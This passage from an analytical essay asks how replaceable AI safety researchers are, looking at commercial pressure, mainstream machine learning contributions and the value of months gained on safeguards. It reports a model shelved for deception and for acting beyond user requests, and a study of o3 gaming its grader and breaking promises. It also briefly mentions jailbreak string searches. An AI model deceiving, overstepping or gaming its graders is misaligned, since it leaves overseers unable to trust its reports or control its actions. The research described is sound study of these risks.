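A company can also act before customers run into a fault. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but in late September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the model had shown what OpenAI regarded as high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without asking for further directions. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

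This is good evidence for the view that others would reach the same results anyway, because customers would mind these faults too. A firm that gives an AI agent access to its email doesn't want the agent to do things nobody requested or lie about what it has done. OpenAI gave up a planned release in a very competitive market without waiting for customers to complain.

OpenAI's decision to shelve a new model is weaker evidence about what would have happened without safety researchers. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the decision followed concerns researchers had raised during internal testing, and OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained it. A company without such staff might have released the model and learned about its faults from customers. OpenAI was also under political pressure. *OpenAI delays latest model over security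 concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

Beaumont also reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Customers pay for persistence, and if it also makes a model more likely to overstep, preventing the overstepping may make the model less useful to them.

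Tests before release work best on faults that show up during testing. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, studied a fault that may not show up. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's answers. The model may learn to do what the developer intended, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intended, the two models behave identically.

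To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader. They gave two copies of the model extra training on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, and the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

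They ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 percent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 percent and 9 percent. The effect of what the model had learned about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

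So the ordinary training that makes a model more capable can also make it more likely to do whatever it predicts its grader will reward. Standard tests may not reveal this, because a test is another grader. If the late version predicted that testers reward honesty, it would look very honest in tests. The trend varied between tasks, though, and o3 had further safety training before its release, so the figures don't describe the released product. OpenAI's staff helped find the problem, which shows that a developer was willing to look for it, but not that it would have done so for commercial reasons alone.

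### Symptoms and causes

The main reply to the case for commercial pressure is that such pressure leads developers to fix symptoms without fixing their causes. Suppose a developer finds that its model claims to have finished work it hasn't done, and trains the model on many such cases until it stops. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to avoid only the lies people catch. Complaints fall either way, so the developer has no commercial reason to find out which happened.

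Højmark and colleagues make a similar point about the problem they study. The usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal is to train it on more varied examples, including some where that goal leads to the wrong answer. But a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward will score well on those examples too, so training has no errors to correct.

But an unsolved cause keeps producing symptoms, and removing them one at a time gets expensive. Suppose it costs $1 million to remove one symptom and $20 million to remove the cause. A company facing 5 symptoms will spend $5 million and leave the cause alone, but a company facing 50 will save $30 million by removing the cause. General-purpose AI agents work in so many settings that their developers often face enough symptoms to make removing the cause cheaper. Garfinkel's robot is an extreme case, since nobody could write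 a separate rule for every object in every house.

This answer is convincing for faults that keep appearing in new forms, such as misunderstood instructions. It doesn't work for a cause with few visible symptoms, and better testing can make matters worse. If improved graders cut the visible symptoms from 50 to 5, it again becomes easier to patch them than to fix the cause, which is as strong as before. Hidden goals and grader-pleasing could both persist this way in a model that customers are happy with.

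### Records of what developers fixed

Much of this disagreement is about what companies do, so records of what they fixed, when and why could settle a good deal of it. Public records mostly describe events. In OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026), for example, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, an AI-generated summary describes what happened, and a further note explains why the database lists it as an incident or hazard. To test the four conditions, a record would have to follow each fault from its discovery to its repair. It would need to include:

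- when someone first noticed the fault, and whether that person worked on safety, worked on the product or was a customer
- when customers or regulators first penalised the company for it
- what the fix cost, and who had developed the method
- whether the fault returned in the next model

Researchers could compare faults that customers complained about with equally serious ones that they didn't. If companies fixed both at about the same speed, something other than commercial pressure, perhaps their safety teams, would be prompting the fixes. Researchers could also check whether a fault returned in the next model, which would help show whether the company had removed the cause or only a symptom.

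Comparing companies with large and small safety teams would also help, but companies copy each other's methods. A developer with almost no safety staff might fix a fault as quickly as Anthropic did by using a technique that Anthropic had published. The most informative cases would be faults for which no safety researcher, in a company or a university, had proposed a solution when the first complaints arrived. The time from those complaints to a working fix would be a direct estimate of how long commercial pressure alone takes to produce one.

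Companies would also have to list the faults they knew about and decided not to fix. They have little reason to publish such a list, and without it the records would make commercial pressure look more effective than it is.

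## How much mainstream machine learning contributes without safety motives

People with no commercial reason to work on safety may also solve safety problems while working on something else. Machine learning researchers publish tens of thousands of papers a year, and most of them aren't thinking about AI catastrophes. If enough of their work helps prevent a catastrophe anyway, dedicated safety researchers are easier to replace than you would expect from how few of them there are.

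### Leech's model

Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, argued that academics in neighbouring areas contribute at least as much to AI safety, to within an order of magnitude, as the dedicated safety community. Gavin Leech, a PhD student at the time, was confident that the contribution was notable but not about the exact figures. The model goes like this:

1. Count the academic computer scientists who work on AI. Leech's estimate was 84,000 to 103,000.
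2. Estimate the share of their work that goes on capabilities (C) and the share that goes on short-term safety (S), which means making existing systems safe.
3. Estimate how much capabilities work is also short-term safety work (CS). Stopping noise from breaking a system, for example, is both.
4. Estimate how much short-term safety work also helps to control far more advanced systems (SL).
5. Calculate the relevant share, which is (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL), and multiply it by the headcount.
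6. Cut the result by 80 percent, because work aimed at something else is less useful than work aimed at the problem.

Leech guessed the four shares in a spreadsheet and wrote that none of them was obvious. As an illustration, suppose there are 100,000 academics, with C at 80 percent, S at 1 percent, CS at 5 percent and SL at 10 percent. The relevant share is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.5 percent, which is 500 people. After the 80 percent cut, they are equivalent to 100 dedicated researchers. Leech found 94 people who had posted on the field's main research forum since late 2018, only 37 of them full-time, so the academics' contribution would about equal that of the existing field.

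Both halves of the formula include SL, so the total is proportional to it. Leech acknowledged that someone who thinks today's problems have nothing to do with those of much more powerful systems will set SL near zero and estimate almost no contribution, however many academics there are.

The model's estimate is also conservative because it leaves out industry, other academic subjects, and universities' advantage in senior people who can train students. Leech also relied on the overlap shares to capture the effect of "actually trying to solve the problem", so the 80 percent cut may count the same weakness twice.

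Buck Shlegeris, who later co-founded Redwood Research, replied that he put about 30 percent weight on Leech being roughly right. He thought it more likely that untargeted work should be discounted further, because alignment probably needs focused attention. He guessed that the dedicated community did something like 70 percent of the work, weighted by value. If 100 dedicated researchers did 70 percent, everyone else did the work of about 43 such researchers, and the discount on 500 academics would be about 91 percent.

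Another commenter thought that not knowing about catastrophic risk might make someone's work only 10 percent less useful, but wouldn't have been surprised if it were 98 percent less useful. The table shows how much this difference matters, starting from 500 relevant academics (or 5 percent of a field of 10,000) and comparing them with 100 dedicated researchers.

| Discount | What the 500 academics are worth | Their share of all safety work |
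|---|---|---|
| 10% | 450 dedicated researchers | 82% |
| 80% | 100 | 50% |
| 90% | 50 | 33% |
| 98% | 10 | 9% |

Raising the discount from 90 to 98 percent removes four-fifths of the estimated contribution, and nobody has measured what the discount should be. As a check on the model, Leech listed nine useful mainstream ideas from about two decades, including inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do. He said that two pieces of work by the dedicated safety community in 2019 seemed more important than any of the nine. Shlegeris pointed out that this fitted badly with the model's conclusion. Leech answered that the nine were only examples he had come across. In a later review of the post, he judged that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound."

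I'd add one more objection from the comments, in the form of an example.

 

Total hours are a useful measure of what academics contribute to safety only where one kind of work can substitute for another. Suppose safety requires both giving a model the right goal and keeping that goal stable in unfamiliar situations. If academics do a great deal of work on stability and none on goals, their total hours will be large, but nobody will have a safe system.

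### What the paper counts measure

Several groups have counted papers instead of people. *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2 percent of all AI research. Its publisher, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counts as safety research work on making AI systems do their intended job with few harmful side effects in real use. That includes robustness, explainability and bias, but not most work on privacy.

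*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) searched 102,329 conference papers for keywords and used a language model to check the matches. It counted bias and fairness as ethics, but robustness and explainability as safety. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) defined safety more narrowly, as covering misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems. A forum post, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026), applied a similar approach to the three main machine learning conferences.

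| Count | Papers covered | Share on safety |
|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI articles in English, 2018–2023 | about 2% |
| Roytburg and Miller | 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | 2.8%, leaving out papers that mix safety and ethics |
| Silva | 10 conferences, 2020–2025 | 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | 3 conferences, 2019–2026 | 0.3% in 2019, 8.3% in 2026 |

ETO's definition is the broadest, but its figure is well below the latest conference figures, partly because ETO compared safety with a much larger body of AI research and its count ends in 2023, before the steepest growth. Even for the same papers, the definition changes the count a lot. Silva checked 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety against a narrower definition, and only 27 percent met it. Silva classified another 31 percent as work on reliability and explanation, and 32 percent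 as general machine learning.

None of these counts measures the contribution Leech had in mind. Someone who writes a paper on loss of control probably worries about it at least a little, so growth under a narrow definition is mostly growth in targeted work. Accidental contributions are more likely to be among the reliability and general papers that narrow counts exclude. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a definition that counts research as AI safety only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue that this definition conflicts with how safety researchers talk about the field. It would also rule out accidental safety research.

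Paper counts are also becoming less informative, because AI tools have made papers quicker to write. In October 2026 arXiv, the site where most AI researchers post their papers before peer review, began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called this a stopgap and reported that monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported 42,000 submissions in October. Avasthi (2026) wrote that submissions to the AI category had grown more than sixfold in the same two years. Splitting the same ideas into twice as many papers doesn't double a researcher's contribution. Safety's share of papers is a more reliable measure than the raw number, provided the tools speed up every topic about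 equally.

### Four tools that came from elsewhere

Particular techniques are better evidence of what untargeted work has given to safety.

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples, images that a neural network mislabels after changes too small to see. They treated these as a puzzle about how networks learn. Other researchers proposed defences, and in 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested nine from a single conference, breaking six completely and one partly. Safety researchers adopted from this research the practice of testing a safeguard against an attacker who knows how it works. They also used its methods of attack. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues adapted its automated search methods to find strings of characters that made chatbots answer dangerous requests.

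**Uncertainty estimation.** Weather forecasters were scoring probability forecasts by 1950. In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues showed that modern neural networks were often overconfident, and that dividing their output scores by a single number fixed much of the problem. If a network gives two options scores of 2 and 0, it assigns the first a probability of 88 percent. Dividing both scores by 2 lowers that to 73 percent. Researchers at Anthropic later used calibration to study whether language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. But a well-calibrated model can still lie about its confidence, a possibility weather forecasters had no reason to consider.

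Much mainstream interpretability work produces pictures of which parts of an input mattered to a model. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular methods produced much the same picture after the researchers scrambled the model's learned weights, so the picture revealed little about what the model had learned. A commenter on Leech's post estimated that over 90 percent of explainability research had very little value for understanding how models work inside. Other mainstream tools proved more useful. In 2016 Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes, simple classifiers that test whether a model's internal activity contains some piece of information. Safety researchers now use probes to look for signs of deception. Sparse autoencoders draw on a 1996 model of the brain's visual system by Bruno Olshausen and David Field.

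Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang proposed machine unlearning in 2015 as a way to remove the influence of people's data from a system without completely retraining it. One later method splits the data into, say, 20 parts and trains a separate model on each, so deleting one person's record means retraining only one of the 20. In 2024 safety researchers took up unlearning as a way to remove knowledge useful for making weapons. The older methods helped less with this, because dangerous knowledge isn't confined to a few records that somebody can list. Jakub Łucki and colleagues then showed that training on as few as ten unrelated examples could bring back most of what one leading method had supposedly removed.

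In all four cases, people outside the safety community supplied a tool, and people worried about dangerous models did much of the work of adapting it. Dividing the credit into shares is misleading when a safeguard needs both the tool and the adaptation. Suppose academics did 90 percent of the work on a technique, and without safety researchers nobody would have finished the last 10 percent for another three years. The safety researchers' 10 percent made the technique available three years sooner.

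Formal verification can prove that a program meets a precise specification, and computer scientists have worked on it for decades. But another commenter on Leech's post pointed out that nobody knows how to specify a property such as not manipulating people. Until somebody does, better proof methods can't establish that a model has that property.

### Questions the mainstream left alone

Machine learning researchers had long studied whether a model still performs well on unfamiliar data, but they paid much less attention to whether it might stay competent while pursuing the wrong goal. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described that danger in 2019, and in 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated a version of it at a major conference. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran skilfully past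 it to the right-hand end. The demonstration also came from people concerned about misalignment, so it doesn't show when mainstream researchers would have found the problem on their own.

According to *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, papers on scheming, monitoring and tests for dangerous capabilities were almost absent from the three conferences until after the early 2020s, and they are still rare. Of 2,328 safety papers, 34 were about scheming and deception, nine about control (limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned), and five about models deliberately given a fault so that researchers can study it. Silva found that theoretical work on ideal agents fell from 17.6 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 percent in 2025. The number of these papers hardly changed, from about six to about eight, while the total number of safety papers grew.

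These figures understate how much work there is, since safety researchers often publish in workshops, company reports and forum posts instead. Lack of interest also explains only part of the delay, because experiments on scheming had to wait for capable enough models. But theoretical work on agents didn't need such models, and mainstream researchers have still done little of it.

### Is the later interest independent?

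Growth in mainstream safety research looks like good evidence that others would have done the work. At the three conferences, safety papers with no identified link to a safety organisation or funder on the forum post's list rose from 4 of 9 in 2019 to 804 of 954 in 2026, although the search missed some links.

However, researchers can take up questions from the safety community without taking its money. Roytburg and Miller trace the technical field back to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, to effective altruism, and to a 2016 agenda that restated their worries as machine learning problems. Some of the influence was deliberate. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, gave safety grants to academics, many of them from outside the community. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, a forum post,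 urged safety researchers to publish their main ideas where academics would read them. Even uncertainty estimation wasn't entirely separate, since Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel cited AI safety as one reason for developing their widely used 2016 method for spotting unfamiliar inputs.

ChatGPT is the main rival explanation for the growth in safety research. Safety's share of papers in Silva's count rose from 1.5 percent in 2023 to 4.0 percent in 2024, after academics had begun using a chatbot whose faults they could see for themselves. But public warnings about catastrophic risk also multiplied in 2023, so we can't tell from the timing which of the two caused the rise. ChatGPT was also partly a product of safety work, because it used RLHF, which safety researchers had helped to develop.

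If half of the 804 papers with no link to a safety organisation wouldn't exist without earlier safety work, only 402 of the 954 papers (42 percent instead of 84 percent) are evidence of what the mainstream would have done by itself. Researchers could improve on this guess by tracing citations to see whether the unlinked papers take their questions from linked ones. Comparing countries may also help. ETO's *AI safety* reports that output grew by 365 percent in China between 2019 and 2024 but by only 66 percent in the United States, where many of the dedicated organisations are. That suggests some independent interest, though under ETO's broad definition much of it may be in reliability rather than misalignment.

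If many capable people are already working on a problem, one more will probably speed up results less, so a student choosing a topic now has little need to know why 800 other papers were written. But the reason matters when judging what the safety community has achieved since 2015. If academics took up the same problems because of that community's work, their later interest isn't grounds for dismissing it. Leech expected academic interest to keep growing, but warned that this depended partly on people not declaring victory too early, which would discourage investment.

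## Converting months gained into a change in risk

Finishing a safeguard a few months earlier may decide whether it meets the deadline, or may make no difference. Nobody can know in advance which, but anyone willing to guess a few dates can estimate how much the work lowered the risk.

### The chance of a near miss

The estimate starts from three quantities:

- S, the date when developers would have the safeguard in working use if the researcher hadn't done the work
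- D, the deadline for preventing the catastrophe
- Δ, the time gained, so that with the work the safeguard is in use by the date S − Δ

The work makes a difference only if the deadline falls between S − Δ and S, so that without the work the safeguard would have missed the deadline by less than Δ (a "near miss").

Let X = S − D be the number of months by which the safeguard would be late without the work. A negative X means it would be early. We don't know X, but we can describe our beliefs about it with a probability density g, which gives the chance per month around each possible value. The chance of a near miss is the area under g between 0 and Δ. If Δ is small compared with our uncertainty about X, g hardly changes over that stretch, and the area is close to that of a rectangle with width Δ and height g(0):

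P(near miss) ≈ Δ × g(0)

We also need r, the fall in the probability of catastrophe from having the safeguard in time. If the risk is 20 percent without the safeguard and 18 percent with it, r is 2 percentage points. Then

fall in risk ≈ r × Δ × g(0)

If g is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its height at zero is

g(0) = e^(−μ²/(2σ²)) / (σ√(2π))

Suppose the work gains 3 months, r is 2 points, and we expect the safeguard to arrive exactly on the deadline, with a standard deviation of 24 months, so we are about two-thirds sure that the two dates are within two years of each other. Since μ is 0, the exponential is 1, and g(0) is 1/(24 × 2.507), or about 0.0166 per month. Gaining 3 months therefore gives a 5 percent chance of turning a miss into a success, which lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.10 points, or one in a thousand. If the catastrophe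 would have killed all 8 billion people alive, the work saves 8 million lives on average.

| When we expect the safeguard without the work | Standard deviation | Chance that three months are decisive | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the deadline | 24 months | 5% | 0.10 points |
| 24 months late | 24 months | 3% | 0.06 points |
| 48 months early | 24 months | 0.7% | 0.013 points |
| On the deadline | 60 months | 2% | 0.04 points |

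A safeguard that nobody else would ever have produced lowers the risk by r times the chance that it is ready in time. If that chance is 60 percent, the risk falls by 1.2 points, twelve times as much as in the top row. So a researcher who thinks there is a 1 in 12 chance that nobody else would do the work should value that chance about as highly as three months gained for certain.

The rectangle formula overstates the chance of a near miss when the gain is long. For a gain of 24 months in the top row, it gives 40 percent, but the true area under the curve is 34 percent.

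### Short timelines and near misses

An earlier deadline makes each month gained more valuable for some safety work but not all of it, although people who expect dangerous AI soon often feel that it does for all. Suppose we learn that the deadline will come two years earlier than we thought. A safeguard that we had expected right on the deadline now looks 24 months late, so three months gained on it are worth 0.06 points instead of 0.10. A safeguard that we had expected 48 months early now looks only 24 months early, so the value of three months gained on it rises from 0.013 points to 0.06. If we also come to expect a safeguard two years sooner, perhaps because better models make it easier to develop, the value of three months gained on it doesn't change.

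Greater uncertainty can also raise or lower the value of a month gained. It lowers the value when we expect a close finish, as the bottom row of the table shows. But it raises the value for the safeguard we expect 48 months early, because it makes a close finish more likely. For that safeguard, raising the standard deviation from 24 months to 60 more than doubles the value of three months, from 0.013 points to 0.029.

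The relevant uncertainty is about the gap between the two dates, which can be much smaller than our uncertainty about either one. If S and D have standard deviations σ_S and σ_D and a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the gap is

√(σ_S² + σ_D² − 2ρσ_Sσ_D)

If the standard deviation is 48 months for the safeguard's date and 60 for the deadline, the gap between them has a standard deviation of 77 months when the dates are unrelated and 36 months when their correlation is 0.8. If we expect the two dates to be close, gaining three months reduces risk by about 0.07 points with that correlation, compared with 0.03 without it. A strong correlation is plausible for any safeguard that researchers can develop only on very capable models, because the progress that produces those models also brings the danger closer. It is less plausible for a mathematical theory of how agents reason.

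### What current forecasts imply

Forecasters don't usually predict the deadline for a particular safeguard, but some predict something close to it. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ord's median year is 2038, with an 80 percent chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years after the essay. In a July 2026 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Ord called transformative AI "the deadline for alignment" and kept that median, but couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months.

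Other forecasters use different thresholds, so their medians aren't strictly comparable. Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes off quickly, and Ege Erdil co-wrote the Mechanize essay on technological inevitability.

| Forecaster | What they forecast | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
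| Dwarkesh Patel | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does | 2032 |
| Ord | Transformative AI, as defined above | 2038 |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave one of the shortest forecasts. In early 2025 he expected AI to become smarter than almost all people at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicted that AI would begin rapidly improving itself within 2 to 10 years.

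Ord argues that nobody should adopt a narrow range of AI timelines, because well-informed people from different fields disagree, and choosing one narrow range means assuming that the others see things less clearly. Many forecasters are also very unsure. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, but his 80 percent interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Forecasts have also changed a lot. On the prediction site Metaculus, the average forecast for human-level AI went from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years.

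We can use these distributions to estimate the value of gaining a month. Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential term and gets a 28 percent chance for the current term, 35 percent for the one that begins in January 2029, and 13 percent for the one after that. Spread over 48 months, 35 percent is about 0.73 percent a month. If a safeguard would otherwise arrive during that term, getting it three months earlier has about a 2.2 percent chance of being decisive. With r at 2 points, those three months are worth 0.044 points. For a safeguard due in the following term, three months are worth 0.016 points.

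Ord's own forecast is less concentrated. It puts 40 percent between early 2029 and 2038, or about 0.37 percent a month, so completing a safeguard due in that period three months sooner lowers the risk by 0.022 points. It spreads another 40 percent over nearly nine decades after 2038, so the average reduction falls to about 0.002 points, though it would be higher near the start.

All these values are less than half the 0.10 points in the first example. A standard deviation of 24 months is far too small for most safeguards, and makes sense only for a safeguard whose arrival closely tracks the deadline.

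On either forecast, a long gain on a later safeguard can matter more than a short gain on one due soon. Suppose one project would gain 3 months on a safeguard due in 2030, and another would gain 24 months on an equally useful one due in 2035. On Kokotajlo's distribution, the 24-month gain has about a 6.5 percent chance of being decisive, compared with 2.2 percent for the 3-month gain. On Ord's, the chances are about 9 percent and 1 percent.

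The "equally useful" condition is hard to meet. Nine years before Ord's essay, nobody had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A safeguard built around the details of current models may do little for the systems of 2035, so its r should be smaller the later the deadline is. Ord therefore expects longer timelines to favour work that doesn't depend on those details, such as founding a research field or training students. This work can take years to produce results, but it achieves more when it does.

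The deadline for a specific danger may also fall well before or after transformative AI. Ord told Wiblin that even a superintelligent system might start out like a brilliant new graduate, able to learn any job but lacking decades of experience. Ord guessed that it could take another six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. That would push back the deadline for safeguards against a gradual loss of economic control, but it would have less effect on the deadline for safeguards against hacking, which AI systems can already do well.

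### Whether a point of risk is always worth the same

So far a one-point fall in risk has counted the same whenever it happens. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a rough research note, drops that assumption. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045, and considers how good the future would be in each if AI didn't take over. A safeguard that prevents takeover doesn't achieve much if the world then falls under a permanent dictatorship.

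Mia and Will, who wrote the note, each estimated the chance of getting through several such problems and multiplied the results. Mia got 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045, and Will got 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Mia's figures are roughly three to five times Will's, but both are highest for 2035, exceeding 2027 by 29 percent for Mia and 54 percent for Will. On these figures, lowering takeover risk by 1 percentage point with a 2035 deadline does as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points with a 2027 deadline.

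They think experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet that threshold. If there is more time, governments and other researchers are more likely to deal with the risk. S then moves earlier relative to D, so near misses become rarer. They are less sure that the same applies to funders, who can't easily spend tens of billions of dollars before 2027 but could build up research groups by 2035. They admit that many of the probabilities are guesses, so I trust the direction of the difference more than its size.

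### Adoption, missing parts and side effects

The formula uses the date when a safeguard comes into use, but researchers usually know only when they finished the research. If adoption always takes 24 months, finishing the research a month sooner still brings the safeguard into use a month sooner, but the research must be finished 24 months before the deadline. Results that looked comfortably early may therefore be close to the deadline, which makes months gained on them more valuable, and results that looked just in time will probably be late.

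Developers may also adopt new methods only at certain points. Suppose a company changes its training methods once a year, when it starts on a new model. A paper that appears three months early has a 25 percent chance of getting its method adopted a year sooner and a 75 percent chance of making no difference, so the average gain is still three months. But if the company would ignore the method until an accident forced it to act, publishing early gains no time.

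A safeguard often has several parts, and its critical path is the chain of dependent steps that determines the earliest date the whole safeguard can be ready. Suppose a way to detect deceptive models will be ready in month 50, but companies can't act on its warnings until they have a way to retrain those models, which will take until month 56. Finishing the detector in month 47 wouldn't make the safeguard ready any sooner, but finishing the retraining method three months early would bring it forward by three months. If a researcher thinks there is only a one in four chance that their part will finish last, and by a clear margin, the expected gain is a quarter of what it would be if that were certain, so 0.10 points becomes 0.025. Early RLHF lost some of its head start this way because the research meant to follow it also needed larger models.

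Some parts may not be ready by the deadline. If a technique works only alongside two others, and each of those has an independent 50 percent chance of being ready, r falls to a quarter. In practice the chances won't be independent, since a late deadline gives all three more time. Credit is also hard to add up when techniques depend on each other. If all three are ready and none would have worked without the others, each team can truthfully say that the whole 2 points would have been lost without its technique. The three claims add up to 6 points, although the total gain was only 2.

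Other safeguards help before any deadline. If using a technique prevents smaller harms equivalent to 0.01 points a month, gaining three months adds 0.03 points of benefit, however far away the catastrophe is. Early use can also make a safeguard work better at the deadline, because engineers have had time to find its faults. Suppose its effect grows steadily from zero to the full 2 points over its first 12 months of use. For the safeguard we expect 48 months before the deadline, gaining three months then reduces risk by 0.022 points instead of 0.013, because the extra time can help even if the safeguard would already have been in use for nearly a year by the deadline.

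The danger may also last for a period instead of falling on one date. If the 2 points of avoidable risk are spread evenly over the 24 months after D, a safeguard that arrives halfway through still prevents half of that risk. If the safeguard's arrival date has a standard deviation of 24 months, gaining three months then reduces risk by about 0.085 points, whether we expect the safeguard at D or two years later. Work that looks late therefore reduces risk more when the danger is spread over a long period than when it falls on a single date.

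The largest correction may be for safety work that also speeds up dangerous systems. Such work can do net harm even if it speeds up its own safeguard more than it speeds up the danger. Suppose a project brings its safeguard forward by three months and the deadline by one. The safeguard gains two months relative to the deadline, which is worth 0.067 points on the figures in the first example. But if ten other safeguards of the same kind each lose a month, their combined loss is 0.33 points.

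Such a project does as much harm as good if it brings the deadline forward by 3/11 of a month, or about eight days. Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days, while Habryka attributed at least four to eight weeks of acceleration to RLHF. On these invented figures, the work would have done net good by Christiano's estimate and net harm by Habryka's. The loss from an earlier deadline would be smaller if progress on the other safeguards depended on better models, since those models would also arrive earlier.

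### Other estimates of what a month is worth

One guess is that each doubling of the time between when people understand the basic shape of what will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and when strong superintelligence arrives is worth around 0.5 to 1 percent of the future. AGI here means AI with roughly human-level abilities across the board.

The value of extra months depends on how long the period would otherwise last. Adding 3 months to a period of L months is log₂((L + 3)/L) of a doubling. If the period would otherwise last 12 months, that is 0.32 of a doubling, worth 0.16 to 0.32 percent of the future. If it would last 60 months, it is 0.07 of a doubling, worth 0.035 to 0.07 percent. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives an older estimate that the last stretch, from AGI to superintelligence, would probably take less than a year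 unless people chose to go slower. The whole period starts before AGI, so it could be considerably longer.

If a catastrophe would destroy everything of value, gaining one percent of the future's value is equivalent to cutting risk by one percentage point, so we can compare this guess with the worked example. Three extra months before superintelligence give every safeguard more time, yet if the period is 60 months long, under this guess they are worth less than the 0.10 points for a single safeguard in the example. Someone who believes the guess and expects a long period should conclude that the example is too generous about either r or the chance of a near miss.

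The guess also assumes that people will understand what superintelligence consists of before they build it. One critic expects the opposite order, in which case the period from understanding to building would have a negative length, and doubling it would make things worse.

Nick Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) instead treats safety progress as a yearly percentage cut in the remaining risk. In most of its scenarios, the cut is 5 or 10 percent a year before AGI. Once developers have AGI but haven't fully deployed it, researchers can study the real system and use it to help them, so the rate rises to 70 percent a year for about three and a half months. It then drops to 25 percent for a year and slows further after that. The table converts those rates into months, assuming a 20 percent risk when AGI arrives.

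| Stage | Assumed cut per year | Risk at the start | Fall from one month's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI, slower rate | 5% | 20% | 0.09 points |
| Before AGI, faster rate | 10% | 20% | 0.17 points |
| First months after AGI | 70% | 20% | 1.9 points |
| The following year | 25% | 14% | 0.33 points |

These are months of progress by the whole field, so they give another check on the worked example. A safeguard with an r of 2 points removes a tenth of a 20 percent risk. At the rates before AGI, the whole field would need one to two years to reduce the risk that much. Very few single techniques can be that important, so r should be well below 2 points for most of them.

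Bostrom then works out how long it would be worth delaying the launch of superintelligence, counting only the interests of people alive today. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 after a successful launch. Each month of waiting therefore gives each person roughly a 1 in 480 chance of dying before the benefits arrive. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay in the simplest model is about eight months. By then the risk is down to about 18.6 percent, and the safety gained in another month no longer outweighs the deaths during that month.

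The near-miss formula assumes that the deadline is fixed whether or not the safeguard is ready. If whoever controls the launch waits until the risk is low enough, an early safeguard mostly brings the launch forward. In a version of Bostrom's model where safety progress halves the risk every year, the best delay is 4.5 years if the initial risk is 99 percent and 2.3 years if it is 20 percent, and the risk at launch is about 4 percent in both cases. Earlier safety work would then bring two more years of cures and longer lives, with almost no change in the chance of catastrophe. The formula fits better where competition sets the date and developers launch with whatever safeguards they have. Real companies fall somewhere in between. OpenAI, for example, cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over its safety but released a successor within weeks.

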